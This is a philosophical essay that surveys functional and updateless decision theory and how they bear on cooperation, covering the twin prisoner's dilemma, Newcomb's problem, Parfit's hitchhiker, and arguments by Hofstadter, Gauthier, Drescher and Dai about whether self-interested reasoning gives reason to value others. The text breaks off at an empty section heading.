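# Cooperation under functional decision theory, and whether it gives reason to value others

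## The prisoner's dilemma with a twin, and rival rules of choice

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as an alternative to the two standard theories in philosophy. They treat a person's choice as the output of a decision function, a mathematical mapping from beliefs, goals and observations to an act. More than one person can compute the same function, and so can a good predictor. Under FDT, one should choose the output that makes the whole world go best by one's own values. An agent who follows FDT can have reason to cooperate with someone she will never meet, cannot talk to and could not punish.

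This raises the questions of when such reasoning supports cooperation, and whether it gives anyone reason to value other people or only reason to deal with them. The puzzles behind these questions are older than FDT. Mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and in 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a driver stranded in a desert.

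### The prisoner's dilemma

In the usual story, the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells. In the version in Arbital's online explanation, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each robber faces one year in prison, and testifying against the other takes a year off his own sentence and adds two years to his partner's. If both keep silent, each serves one year; if both testify, each serves two; if only one testifies, he goes free and his partner serves three. Each robber therefore saves a year by testifying, whatever his partner does, but if both testify, they serve twice as long as if both had kept silent.

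In the general form of the game, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. A player who defects alone receives T, and one who cooperates alone receives S, where T > R > P > S. Defecting dominates cooperating, meaning that a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

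The payoffs can stand for anything the players want, so the dilemma doesn't depend on selfishness. Two people devoted to different charities can face it too. In a gentler example from the encyclopedia, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would rather have two caps than one. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. Each does better by keeping it, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both keep their caps than if they swap. An exchange is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when nothing ensures that either side will deliver.

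People who play repeatedly can sustain cooperation by rewarding or punishing each other's earlier moves, but this isn't possible when each player moves only once and they have no contact.

### A twin in the other room

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a dilemma of this single-move kind, in which an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. The two players reason in the same way from the same considerations, and they know it. They sit in separate rooms and neither can affect what the other does. The dollars stand for whatever each player values:

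| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Decision theorists compare acts with uncertain results by their expected utility, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the example of an act with a nine in ten chance of bringing the agent a benefit B and a one in ten chance of making the agent lose a benefit twice as great. Its expected benefit is 0.9 × B − 0.1 × 2B, or 0.7B.

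The probabilities have to take account of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He has overlooked that studying makes him more likely to pass. Philosophers agree about this case but disagree about acts that are signs of a good outcome without causing it.

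Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. The agent cannot influence her twin, so she uses the same p to evaluate both acts. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so an agent who follows CDT defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each of them gets $1,000.

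Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she had done. Learning that she had cooperated would be strong evidence that her twin had cooperated too, so she sets p close to 1 when she considers cooperating and close to 0 when she considers defecting. She therefore expects roughly $1,000,000 from cooperating and roughly $1,000 from defecting, and she cooperates. Causal theorists object that cooperating is, in the encyclopedia's words, "auspicious but not efficacious". They accept that it would be good news but deny that good news is a reason to act.

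An FDT agent also cooperates, because she reasons that she and her twin are computing the same function, whose output determines both choices. Philosophers disagree about how alike two agents must be to count as computing the same function.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick got his puzzle from a physicist, William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

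Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so a follower of CDT takes both. A follower of EDT calculates that taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that Nozick tried the puzzle on many friends and students. Nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over which answer was right. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

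The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that someone who expects to face the problem would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds to the choice and ignores the reasoning behind it, so anyone can have the million by predictably taking one box. This is a fair answer to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality, but it will not persuade convinced two-boxers, who already accept that one-boxers do better but argue that choosing now cannot change what is in a box.

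Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. In his version, which has the payoffs in the table above, each prisoner may take $1,000 or decline it, and by declining he gives his partner $1,000,000. A prisoner's own choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million himself. He gets it if and only if his partner declines the thousand. Newcomb's problem differs only in this condition, since the person choosing gets the million if and only if someone predicts that he will decline his own thousand.

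Lewis closes that gap by first arguing that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. He then argues that nobody has to make a prediction at all, and that the million need only depend on some process that could have served as the basis for one. An excellent process would be to make a replica of the person choosing, put it in a replica of their situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

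EDT can recommend declining even when the replica is a poor one. Suppose the agent gives probability q to the other's choice matching hers, whichever option she chooses. Under EDT, declining is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. EDT therefore recommends declining once q exceeds 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss, while CDT still recommends taking. This low threshold is not evidence that two people who resemble each other so faintly share a decision function.

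Lewis held that a rational prisoner takes the thousand, however sure he is that the two will decide alike. His equivalence rules out cooperating with a twin because she is a twin while taking both of Newcomb's boxes, but it favours neither camp. It also makes Newcomb's problem hard to dismiss as a fantasy, since Lewis remarked that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common".

### A promise that stops paying

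Twins also cooperate under EDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares object to that theory with the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, a lesion in the arteries causes people to love smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent would get $1,000 worth of pleasure from smoking. If she follows EDT, she abstains because abstaining would be evidence that she has no lesion, and so she gives up the pleasure without reducing her risk of cancer. Under some refinements of EDT she smokes, but she then also takes both of Newcomb's boxes and so, if Lewis is right, defects against her twin.

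Parfit's hitchhiker is a harder case, because followers of CDT and EDT both do badly in it. In Parfit's original, his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he offers the only other driver, a stranger, a great reward for a lift home. He can pay only on arrival, and he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying": he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, he would only lose by paying, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. Resolving to keep the promise does not help, because he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do.

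Yudkowsky and Soares give the story higher stakes. The traveller is dying, and her death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The lift costs $1,000, which she would withdraw from a cash machine once she reached the city, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT refuses to pay because she has nothing more to gain by it. A follower of EDT also refuses, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both behind.

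Both travellers judge the act of paying on its own, after they have received the benefit. An agent can instead judge a policy, which is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Suppose the driver misjudges one traveller in a hundred, whether honest or dishonest. Someone whose policy is to pay on reaching the city expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone whose policy is to refuse expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An FDT agent follows the better policy and pays, even though the act of paying, judged on its own in the city, is $1,000 worse than refusing.

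Parfit examined the theory that each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. He argued that, on this theory, it is rational to become trustworthy but irrational to pay when the time comes. He did not think this refuted the theory, because it does not give anyone the aim of being disposed never to act against his own interest if having that disposition would make his life worse. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that a disposition can be rational when the act it leads to is not. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. Some causal theorists accept the idea and hold that a rational person's plans and later acts can conflict.

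### Instrumental and intrinsic concern

An agent can pay the driver, or cooperate with her twin, without caring about either of them. In *Can you control the past*, Carlsmith describes a twin case in which a deterministic AI system plays against a perfect copy of itself. He stipulates that the system wants money only for itself and does not care about its copies, so any reason it has to benefit the copy is instrumental.

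Instrumental concern for someone means valuing her good because it serves one's own ends, while intrinsic concern means valuing it for its own sake. The two motives can coincide in a single act. As Parfit pointed out, I may know that helping you is best for me and yet help you because I love you. Kant's principle, as Parfit (2002) worded it, is to treat rational beings "never merely as a means, but always as ends-in-themselves". The word "merely" means that the principle permits doing business with people one also values. Instrumental concern can also be strong. In Parfit's example, clinging to a rock matters a great deal even though it may be a mere means of escaping death.

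Suppose the payoffs in the twin dilemma are plain money, and the agent cares intrinsically about her twin, giving each dollar that goes to the twin a weight w, against 1 for a dollar of her own. Cooperating costs her $1,000 and brings the twin $1,000,000, whatever the twin does. If w is greater than 0.001, she does better by her own values to cooperate, under CDT or any other rule, and she no longer faces a dilemma. With the same concern for a stranger, she would also cooperate with one who reasons nothing like her, and even with one who is certain to defect. An FDT agent without that concern would defect against both.

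## Early attempts to derive regard for others from rational choice, 1983 to 2006

Between 1983 and 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher David Gauthier and the computer scientist Gary Drescher each argued that someone who pursues only her own ends still has reason to treat other people well, even people she will never deal with again. They did not assume that she cares about others, because an agent who already cares about her twin needs no special theory to see why she should cooperate.

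### Hofstadter's superrationality

In a magazine column of June 1983, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) described a prisoner's dilemma he had run by post among twenty friends. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that choice counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. *Scientific American* provided the prize money. The friends had to decide alone, telephone their answers on the day the letter arrived and give a short reason. Hofstadter told them to make as much money as they could for themselves and not to worry about beating the others.

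Their earnings depended on how many of the twenty cooperated:

| Number cooperating | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $57 | |
| 19 | $54 | $95 |
| 11 | $30 | $63 |
| 6 | $15 | $43 |
| 0 | | $19 |

Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate, because he thought the following argument would occur to them:

1. All the players face the same situation, all of them are rational, and they know this about one another.
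2. Reasoning is universal, so whatever answer it dictates to one rational player it dictates to all.
3. Therefore either all the players will cooperate or all of them will defect.
4. A player earns $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter called a group of people "superrational" if they reason in this way and count on one another to do so. Oesterheld writes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that the "super" refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism", and that Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981 had already discussed the basic argument.

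Hofstadter said his argument did not require telepathy between the players. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. He applied the comparison even to a player who has the other nineteen answers in sealed envelopes on her desk. If she first thinks the quotient is 49 and then corrects herself, she changes her belief about the figures in the envelopes, not the figures themselves. He also checked whether players could do better by choosing at random. If two players each cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² dollars. This rises steadily from $1 when p is 0 to $3 when p is 1, so they do best by cooperating with certainty.

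The weak step is the move from "we will all answer alike" to "I should pick the answer that would be best if we all gave it". A player who believes that defecting is rational can agree that all rational players will answer alike, and she expects them all to defect. If she cooperated, she would be making a mistake by her own reasoning, and the others would have no reason to make it too, just as one child's wrong answer to a sum doesn't make other children get it wrong. To compare the $57 each player gets if all cooperate with the $19 each gets if all defect, she has to suppose that the others would have answered differently if she had, which defectors deny. Hofstadter saw part of the difficulty, since he warned that telling players to take their pick of the two uniform outcomes is "100% misleading". He answered that anyone who finds an argument compelling must expect other rational people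 to find it compelling too. That is true, but it is equally true of someone who finds the argument for defecting compelling.

Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice. He wanted to cooperate but thought nothing he did would affect anyone else. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on how cooperation can succeed in repeated games, defected without qualms. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed he was typical, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would earn him roughly three times as much as cooperating. He used his own mind as a model of everyone else's but treated his final decision as an exception.

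Hofstadter complained that the cooperators he heard from had cooperated "for the wrong reasons". One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than about $10 earned by defecting. The experiment is weak evidence about how superrational people would behave, because the letter told the friends only that they were all very bright. Hofstadter later wished he had stressed their rationality and told them to rely on reasoning alone. The experiment is better evidence that intelligent people in the same position do not all reason to the same answer.

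A player who accepts the argument also has to trust the other players to accept it. Bob Wolf, a mathematician who thought defecting was obviously right, invented a game to show this. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses the button gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. No one can gain by exploiting the others, but Wolf said he would still press. Hofstadter described how a slight doubt can grow. A player who wavers a little realises that the others are probably wavering too, which gives her more reason to waver. If each of the other nineteen has an independent chance e of pressing, holding back has an expected value of $1,000 × (1 − e)^19, which falls below $100 once e passes about 11%.

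Hofstadter also tried the idea on his readers. He offered a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and let people claim any number of entries on a postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column closely. The superrational plan was for each of them to roll an imaginary 6,667-sided die and enter once only if a chosen side came up, accepting that almost all of them would drop out. He would then have received one or two postcards, and the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. Instead, over 2,000 postcards arrived. More than half claimed a single entry, but fourteen people wrote down a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros), and some readers devised still larger numbers, so the prize shrank to practically nothing.

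Hofstadter applied the argument to everyday conduct, such as saving water in a drought or turning down the heating during a gas shortage. He held that anyone who knows she is a typical member of a group must act as if her choice were multiplied many times over. On this view, people should restrain themselves for the sake of results that benefit others, but they need not care about those others. He had told readers that feelings of morality and guilt should play no part in the choice, and a superrational player enriches nineteen people only because she expects to earn $57 by doing so. The argument is also limited in practice. Oesterheld, who defends superrationality, points out that people usually have other evidence about how those around them will behave, so their own choices provide less new evidence.

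### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asked what sort of person it is in one's interest to be, and he did not need to assume that rational people think alike. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explained the argument through Gauthier's contrast between two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever has the best expected result for herself, so she keeps an agreement only when that is keeping it. A constrained maximiser keeps an agreement even when breaking it would benefit her more, provided that she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated.

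Suppose a constrained maximiser faces the payoffs in Hofstadter's letter and meets one other person, who will cooperate with probability x. Cooperating has an expected value of 3x dollars for her, and mutual defection is worth $1, so she cooperates if x is greater than one third. She does this even though defecting would always have a higher expected value, 1 + 4x dollars. If she expects the other person to defect, she defects too, so she does not knowingly let herself be exploited.

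Gauthier's argument runs as follows:

1. A person can be either a straightforward maximiser or a constrained one.
2. Other people can tell which she is.
3. Constrained maximisers cooperate with one another, and nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser.
4. Mutual cooperation is worth more to her than mutual defection, so it is rational to be a constrained maximiser if there is any chance of meeting another.
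5. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Cooperating with other constrained maximisers is therefore rational. Suppose that one person in four is a constrained maximiser and that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. With the same payoffs, a constrained maximiser can expect 0.25 × $3 + 0.75 × $1 = $1.50 from meeting a stranger. A straightforward maximiser can expect only $1, because everyone she meets recognises her disposition and defects.

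People are seldom so easy to read. Gauthier acknowledged this and gave a second argument from a weaker assumption, which he called translucency, under which people can detect one another's dispositions but not with certainty. A short calculation shows how good the detection has to be. Let m be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Let a be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let b be the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits her. Suppose that every other meeting ends in mutual defection. With the same payoffs, a constrained maximiser expects 1 + 2ma − (1 − m)b dollars and a straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 4mb. Constrained maximisation therefore pays better when

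a/b > (1 + 3m) / 2m.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if they are more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a straightforward maximiser. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a constrained maximiser expects $1.85 and a straightforward one $1.20. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, the figures are $1.45 and $1.60, so the straightforward maximiser does better. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, the ratio has to exceed 6.5. The first few constrained maximisers in a population therefore need to be much better at telling the two types apart than those who come later.

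Even perfect detection might not be enough. Mintoff pointed out that each of two constrained maximisers cooperates if and only if she expects the other to, so both may defect. One remedy is to say that a constrained maximiser cooperates with all and only constrained maximisers, but this definition is circular. Richmond Campbell suggested avoiding the circularity by testing whether the other person is ready to return cooperation when he moves second. Mintoff tightened this to whether he actually would, and then gave a counterexample. A trustworthy but mistrustful man would return cooperation once he saw it, but he defects when both must move at once. A constrained maximiser who relied on the test would cooperate with him while knowing that he would defect.

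### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Most of the dispute has been about the weak step in Gauthier's argument, from a rational disposition to a rational act. In a review of the book, Gregory Kavka granted that constrained maximisation may well be the more profitable disposition but denied that this makes the acts it leads to rational. In an example he borrowed from Thomas Schelling, a small country may be wise to dispose itself to resist any invasion by a much larger neighbour, because the neighbour will then be less likely to invade, but resisting is irrational if the invasion comes anyway.

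Gauthier accepted this implication of his view, holding that if it is rational for a nation to adopt a policy of nuclear retaliation, it is also rational to retaliate after the threat has failed, even if the only result is a nuclear holocaust. Mintoff called this far from plausible. Gauthier defended the claim by saying that a fully rational person examines the largest stretches of her activity that she can, so she judges her policies first and judges the acts that carry them out by that verdict.

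David Lewis, who had also argued that a rational prisoner defects, replied that a disposition and an act can be judged differently, so a person may be right to commit herself to retaliating but wrong to retaliate. Gauthier called this "schizophrenic" and asked how anyone could form an intention that she knew it would be irrational to carry out. Mintoff answered that people can deliberately expose themselves to influences that will make them irrational in the relevant way.

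Kavka conceded that judging policies before acts may have some merit. But he thought that a rational person also reconsiders a plan when the stakes are high and new information shows that the plan can no longer achieve its purpose. This is a good reason not to launch missiles after deterrence has failed, but a weaker reason to defect against a fellow cooperator. A person tempted to defect has a disposition to cooperate that has already worked, because it led the other person to cooperate. Parfit's hitchhiker is in the same position when she is safe in the city and still has to pay her fare. The nuclear example therefore counts more against Gauthier's general principle than against the cooperation he wanted it to support. Lewis could still say that a person who has secured the other's cooperation would gain by defecting now.

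A person might also close the gap by changing her preferences. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, linked the rationality of morality to "rational self-alteration". If a person came to prefer cooperating with those who would cooperate with her, cooperating with them would no longer go against her preferences. She would have had a self-interested reason to acquire a preference that is not itself self-interested. This is the closest the debate over Gauthier comes to turning instrumental concern into intrinsic concern, although she might come to value the cooperation and not the other person.

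Mintoff concluded that Gauthier's argument failed but that the idea behind it was sound. He objected that Gauthier had treated other people's dispositions as fixed while an agent chooses her own. In his reconstruction, each person predicts what the other will do by imagining himself in the other's place and assuming that the other will act rationally. Gauthier's argument then relies partly on the similarity between rational minds, as Hofstadter's had.

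### Drescher and people in similar positions

Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, set out to show that genuine choice and an ethical dimension to choice are possible in a purely mechanical universe. He drew on both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In a talk three years later, Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, went through the argument in a form that comes down to four premises:

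1. To choose is to carry out a computation that compares what would be the case if one did each of the things one could do.
2. What would be the case if one did something includes facts that doing it does not cause.
3. If another person is solving the same problem correctly, then he would do whatever one would do oneself.
4. The person one can help need not be the person whose choice helps oneself.

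Drescher concluded that it is sometimes rational to help others at a net cost to oneself, if cost means only what the act causes.

Drescher supported the claim about uncaused facts with the example of a property that a state of the universe has if the laws of physics dictate that his right hand will be up a billion years later. In a deterministic universe, if he raises his hand now, the universe had that property a billion years ago. Raising his hand does not change the past or cause anything in it. But if he wanted the universe to have had the property, he would be foolish to keep his hand down on the grounds that the past is fixed. Drescher thought that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem make the same mistake.

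In his prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get $99 each and two defectors get $1 each, while a lone defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets nothing. In effect, each player can either keep $1 or give the other $99. If both can find the correct answer, and both know this, each can predict the other's move by working out their own, so both cooperate. Each could predict the other's answer to a sum in much the same way, by adding up the numbers themselves.

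The argument so far is Hofstadter's. Drescher extended it by dropping the requirement that the two people who reason alike be the two who affect each other. Suppose that Ann can help Ben, Ben can help Carl, and Carl can help Ann, each giving up $1 to provide $99. None of them can repay the person who helps them. But Ann's decision about Ben is just like Carl's decision about her. If all three reason alike, they will choose alike, and each will end up with $99 if they help and $1 if they refuse. Drescher added that Carl need never find out what Ann did for Ben.

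Drescher even held that Ann should help Ben if she already knows that Carl has helped her. He modeled this on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if a simulation shows that the agent, on seeing the money there, would leave the $1,000 in the small one. He maintained that someone who sees the million should still leave the thousand, because a person who would take both would never have found the large box full. He admitted that this was too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk.

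His claim about people who cannot repay is therefore limited. Ann has reason to help Ben even if he can never help anyone, provided that someone whose choice does affect her is deciding in a similar position. She loses that reason if nobody's similar choice could benefit her. Drescher compared the result to the Golden Rule and to Kant's categorical imperative, but said the choice is "still ultimately grounded in your own goals". Ann treats Ben as she would like others to treat her, but she does so because of how others would then treat her. Her concern is instrumental, though it covers more people than ordinary reciprocity does.

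The forum post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* builds on the ethics chapter of Drescher's book, chapter 7, to distinguish moral choices from others. Someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream needs to consider only what the choice will cause. If eating her favourite would shorten another person's life, she must also consider that her decision suggests how others in her position will decide, and have already decided, for the same reason. The example shows how widely the reasoning might apply, but it makes the wrongness of shortening someone's life depend on how other people's similar choices affect the chooser. Many people would say the harm to the victim is enough to make it wrong.

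The weak step is the premise that the other person would do whatever one would do oneself. Drescher defended it for perfectly rational people who know of each other's rationality. He called it an open question whether a weaker version holds among ordinary people. With his payoffs, a weak link would be enough. Helping costs $1 and the possible return is $99, so helping is worthwhile if it comes with a rise of just over one percentage point in the chance that the relevant person helps too. It is harder to say which kinds of link count. Two people might tend to act alike because they come from the same town, and it isn't obvious that one of them can treat the other's choice as something that would vary with her own. Drescher acknowledged that a convincing case would need a theory of what would happen if one acted differently, and that his book only sketched one. He described that theory as perhaps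 a modified form of evidentialism.

### Similarity and detection

Hofstadter and Drescher both assumed that the people whose choices matter reason alike and know that they do. Their arguments do not require people to observe one another, so they can apply to the twin in the next room and to a stranger in another city whom one knows only as a fellow rational thinker. They give no reason to cooperate with an honest person whose mind works quite differently. Gauthier assumed that people can see one another's dispositions, perfectly in his first argument and imperfectly in his second. His constrained maximiser can deal with someone who makes decisions in a completely different way, provided that she can tell he will cooperate, just as the driver in the desert can detect what the traveller will do without resembling her. But she has little evidence of what the other person will do when she cannot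 observe him.

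## From choosing acts to choosing policies and decision functions, 2009 to 2017

Gauthier and Drescher each argued that a rational person keeps her side of an arrangement even when she can no longer gain by it. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, described an arrangement that has already turned out badly for the person who is supposed to pay. Another contributor, Wei Dai, drew on the forum's discussions to propose a theory under which she should still pay. Yudkowsky and Soares list his work among the forerunners of FDT.

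### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a being called Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she was someone who would pay the $100 on tails. Omega is completely honest and can work out what she would have done in a situation that never arose. She had not heard of the arrangement before the toss, and she will never meet Omega again.

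Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Once she has seen tails, the payoffs are the same, but she knows that paying will cost her $100 and refusing will cost her nothing. Nesov noted that if she had heard about the game in time, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she ever refused Omega, and signing would have been well worth it before the toss.

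Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega is right with probability r, the expected value in advance is $5,000 × r − $50 for paying and $5,000 × (1 − r) for refusing, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of CDT and EDT both refuse when Omega asks, even though they would have seen beforehand the value of agreeing to pay.

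Parfit's hitchhiker also pays after the fact, but her policy has already saved her life. In Nesov's case, the policy benefits "other possible selves", in the words of LessWrong's reference article *Counterfactual Mugging*. Nesov also stipulated that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the coin lands the same way in practically every branch of the universe. This rules out making the case easier to accept by supposing that a version of the agent really does collect the $10,000 in another branch.

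An agent who pays must therefore give weight to an outcome that she knows did not happen. According to a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging*, an agent whose preferences cover only worlds in which the coin fell tails has no reason to pay, and one who does pay does so for the part of her values that concerns the world in which it fell heads. She is still acting out of self-interest, although she will never receive the money. A blog post, *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018), discusses a version with $5 and $1,000,000 and likens paying to charity. The comparison would be closer if one person stood to collect on heads and another paid on tails.

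Nesov's readers mostly argued about whether an agent who never made a commitment should act as if she had. One objected that a commitment has to come before the toss, and that someone who has learned the result would be irrational to act as if she hadn't. Another answered that a rational agent should do in any situation whatever she would have wanted to commit herself to doing in it. A third argued that any agent able to alter itself would turn itself into one that pays. This is a good argument about coins that have not landed yet, but it doesn't help the agent in the puzzle, who first hears of the bet after losing it. Changing her character at that point would only lose her $100.

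*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes the more modest view that paying is something like cooperating with one's past self, and that the reason to pay lies outside decision theory. This view may persuade people who find the recommendation to pay absurd. It also gives up the claim that a person who keeps the $100 is mistaken about how to get what she wants.

### Updateless decision theory

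Josh von Korff, a physics student, had thought of such a case before Nesov. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 that von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god each day. Von Korff's rule was to plan all future decisions to maximise expected utility as judged now, then stick to the plan. Easwaran remarked that the result resembled "something Kantian".

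Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, worked out a rule that needs no earlier moment of planning. He asked the reader to imagine being a program that knows its own source code, S, and has a string, X, recording all its memories and sensory data. The program must choose an output, Y. For each possible Y, it works out what would follow in every world it considers possible if S returned Y when given X. It weights the outcomes by the credence each world had before X arrived, and returns the output with the best total. The program uses X to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but not to rule out any worlds.

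In counterfactual mugging, X includes the news that the coin landed tails. If the program returns "pay" on that input, it loses $100 in the tails world and gains $10,000 in the heads world. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains that the program does better on average by paying, because the two worlds have equal weight. The program doesn't change these weights when it learns that it is in the tails world, which is why people came to call the theory updateless decision theory, or UDT.

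Dai (2010) corrected a fault in this rule in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, after considering copies of one agent who have to coordinate on different actions. Suppose that two copies wake in separate rooms, and one learns that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

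Copy 1 tries to work out what would follow from its choosing A. It needs to know what copy 2 would then do. If it assumes that copies always choose alike, both options look worthless. If it assumes that they always choose differently, both options look equally good, so it has no reason to prefer either. Copy 2 is in the same position, and nothing in the rule ensures that they settle on different letters. The difficulty disappears if each copy compares complete policies, which assign a choice to each number:

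| Choice if numbered 1 | Choice if numbered 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, for instance by taking whichever policy comes first in the table. Both then adopt "A if 1, B if 2", each looks up its own number, and they collect the money.

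Dai had assumed that the best overall strategy "would somehow fall out" of choosing each output well, according to a passage quoted in *UDT1.01*. The copies show that it may not. In the revised theory the program chooses the strategy directly. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gave a formal statement of it:

EU(f) = the sum, over every possible course of events E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

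Here f is a policy, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the program follows f, and U(E) is the value of E. The program computes this sum for every policy without using its input. It finds the policy f\* with the highest total, and when the input X arrives, it returns f\*(X).

The probabilities M(f, E) come from what Dai called a mathematical intuition, the program's estimate of what would follow if it were one sort of program or another. McAllister noted that Dai did not explain precisely how this intuition works, which leaves the theory incomplete in an important way. For example, the intuition has to determine whether a stranger who reasons similarly would choose differently if the agent did.

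The answers also depend on the beliefs an agent starts from. An agent who gave heads a probability of h before the toss would value a policy of paying Omega at $10,000 × h − $100 × (1 − h), which is positive if h is more than about 1%. Someone who had always known that the coin would land tails would refuse. One reader of Nesov's post was sure that paying was right but admitted having trouble saying which worlds the agent should add up, and by what rules.

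Another commenter imagined a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet one of the two, No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should refuse if p is above about 33%. An updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega on the grounds that she has in fact met Omega, because meeting Omega is itself an observation. Her defenders have to say that she had little reason to expect No-mega in the first place.

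### Subjunctive dependence

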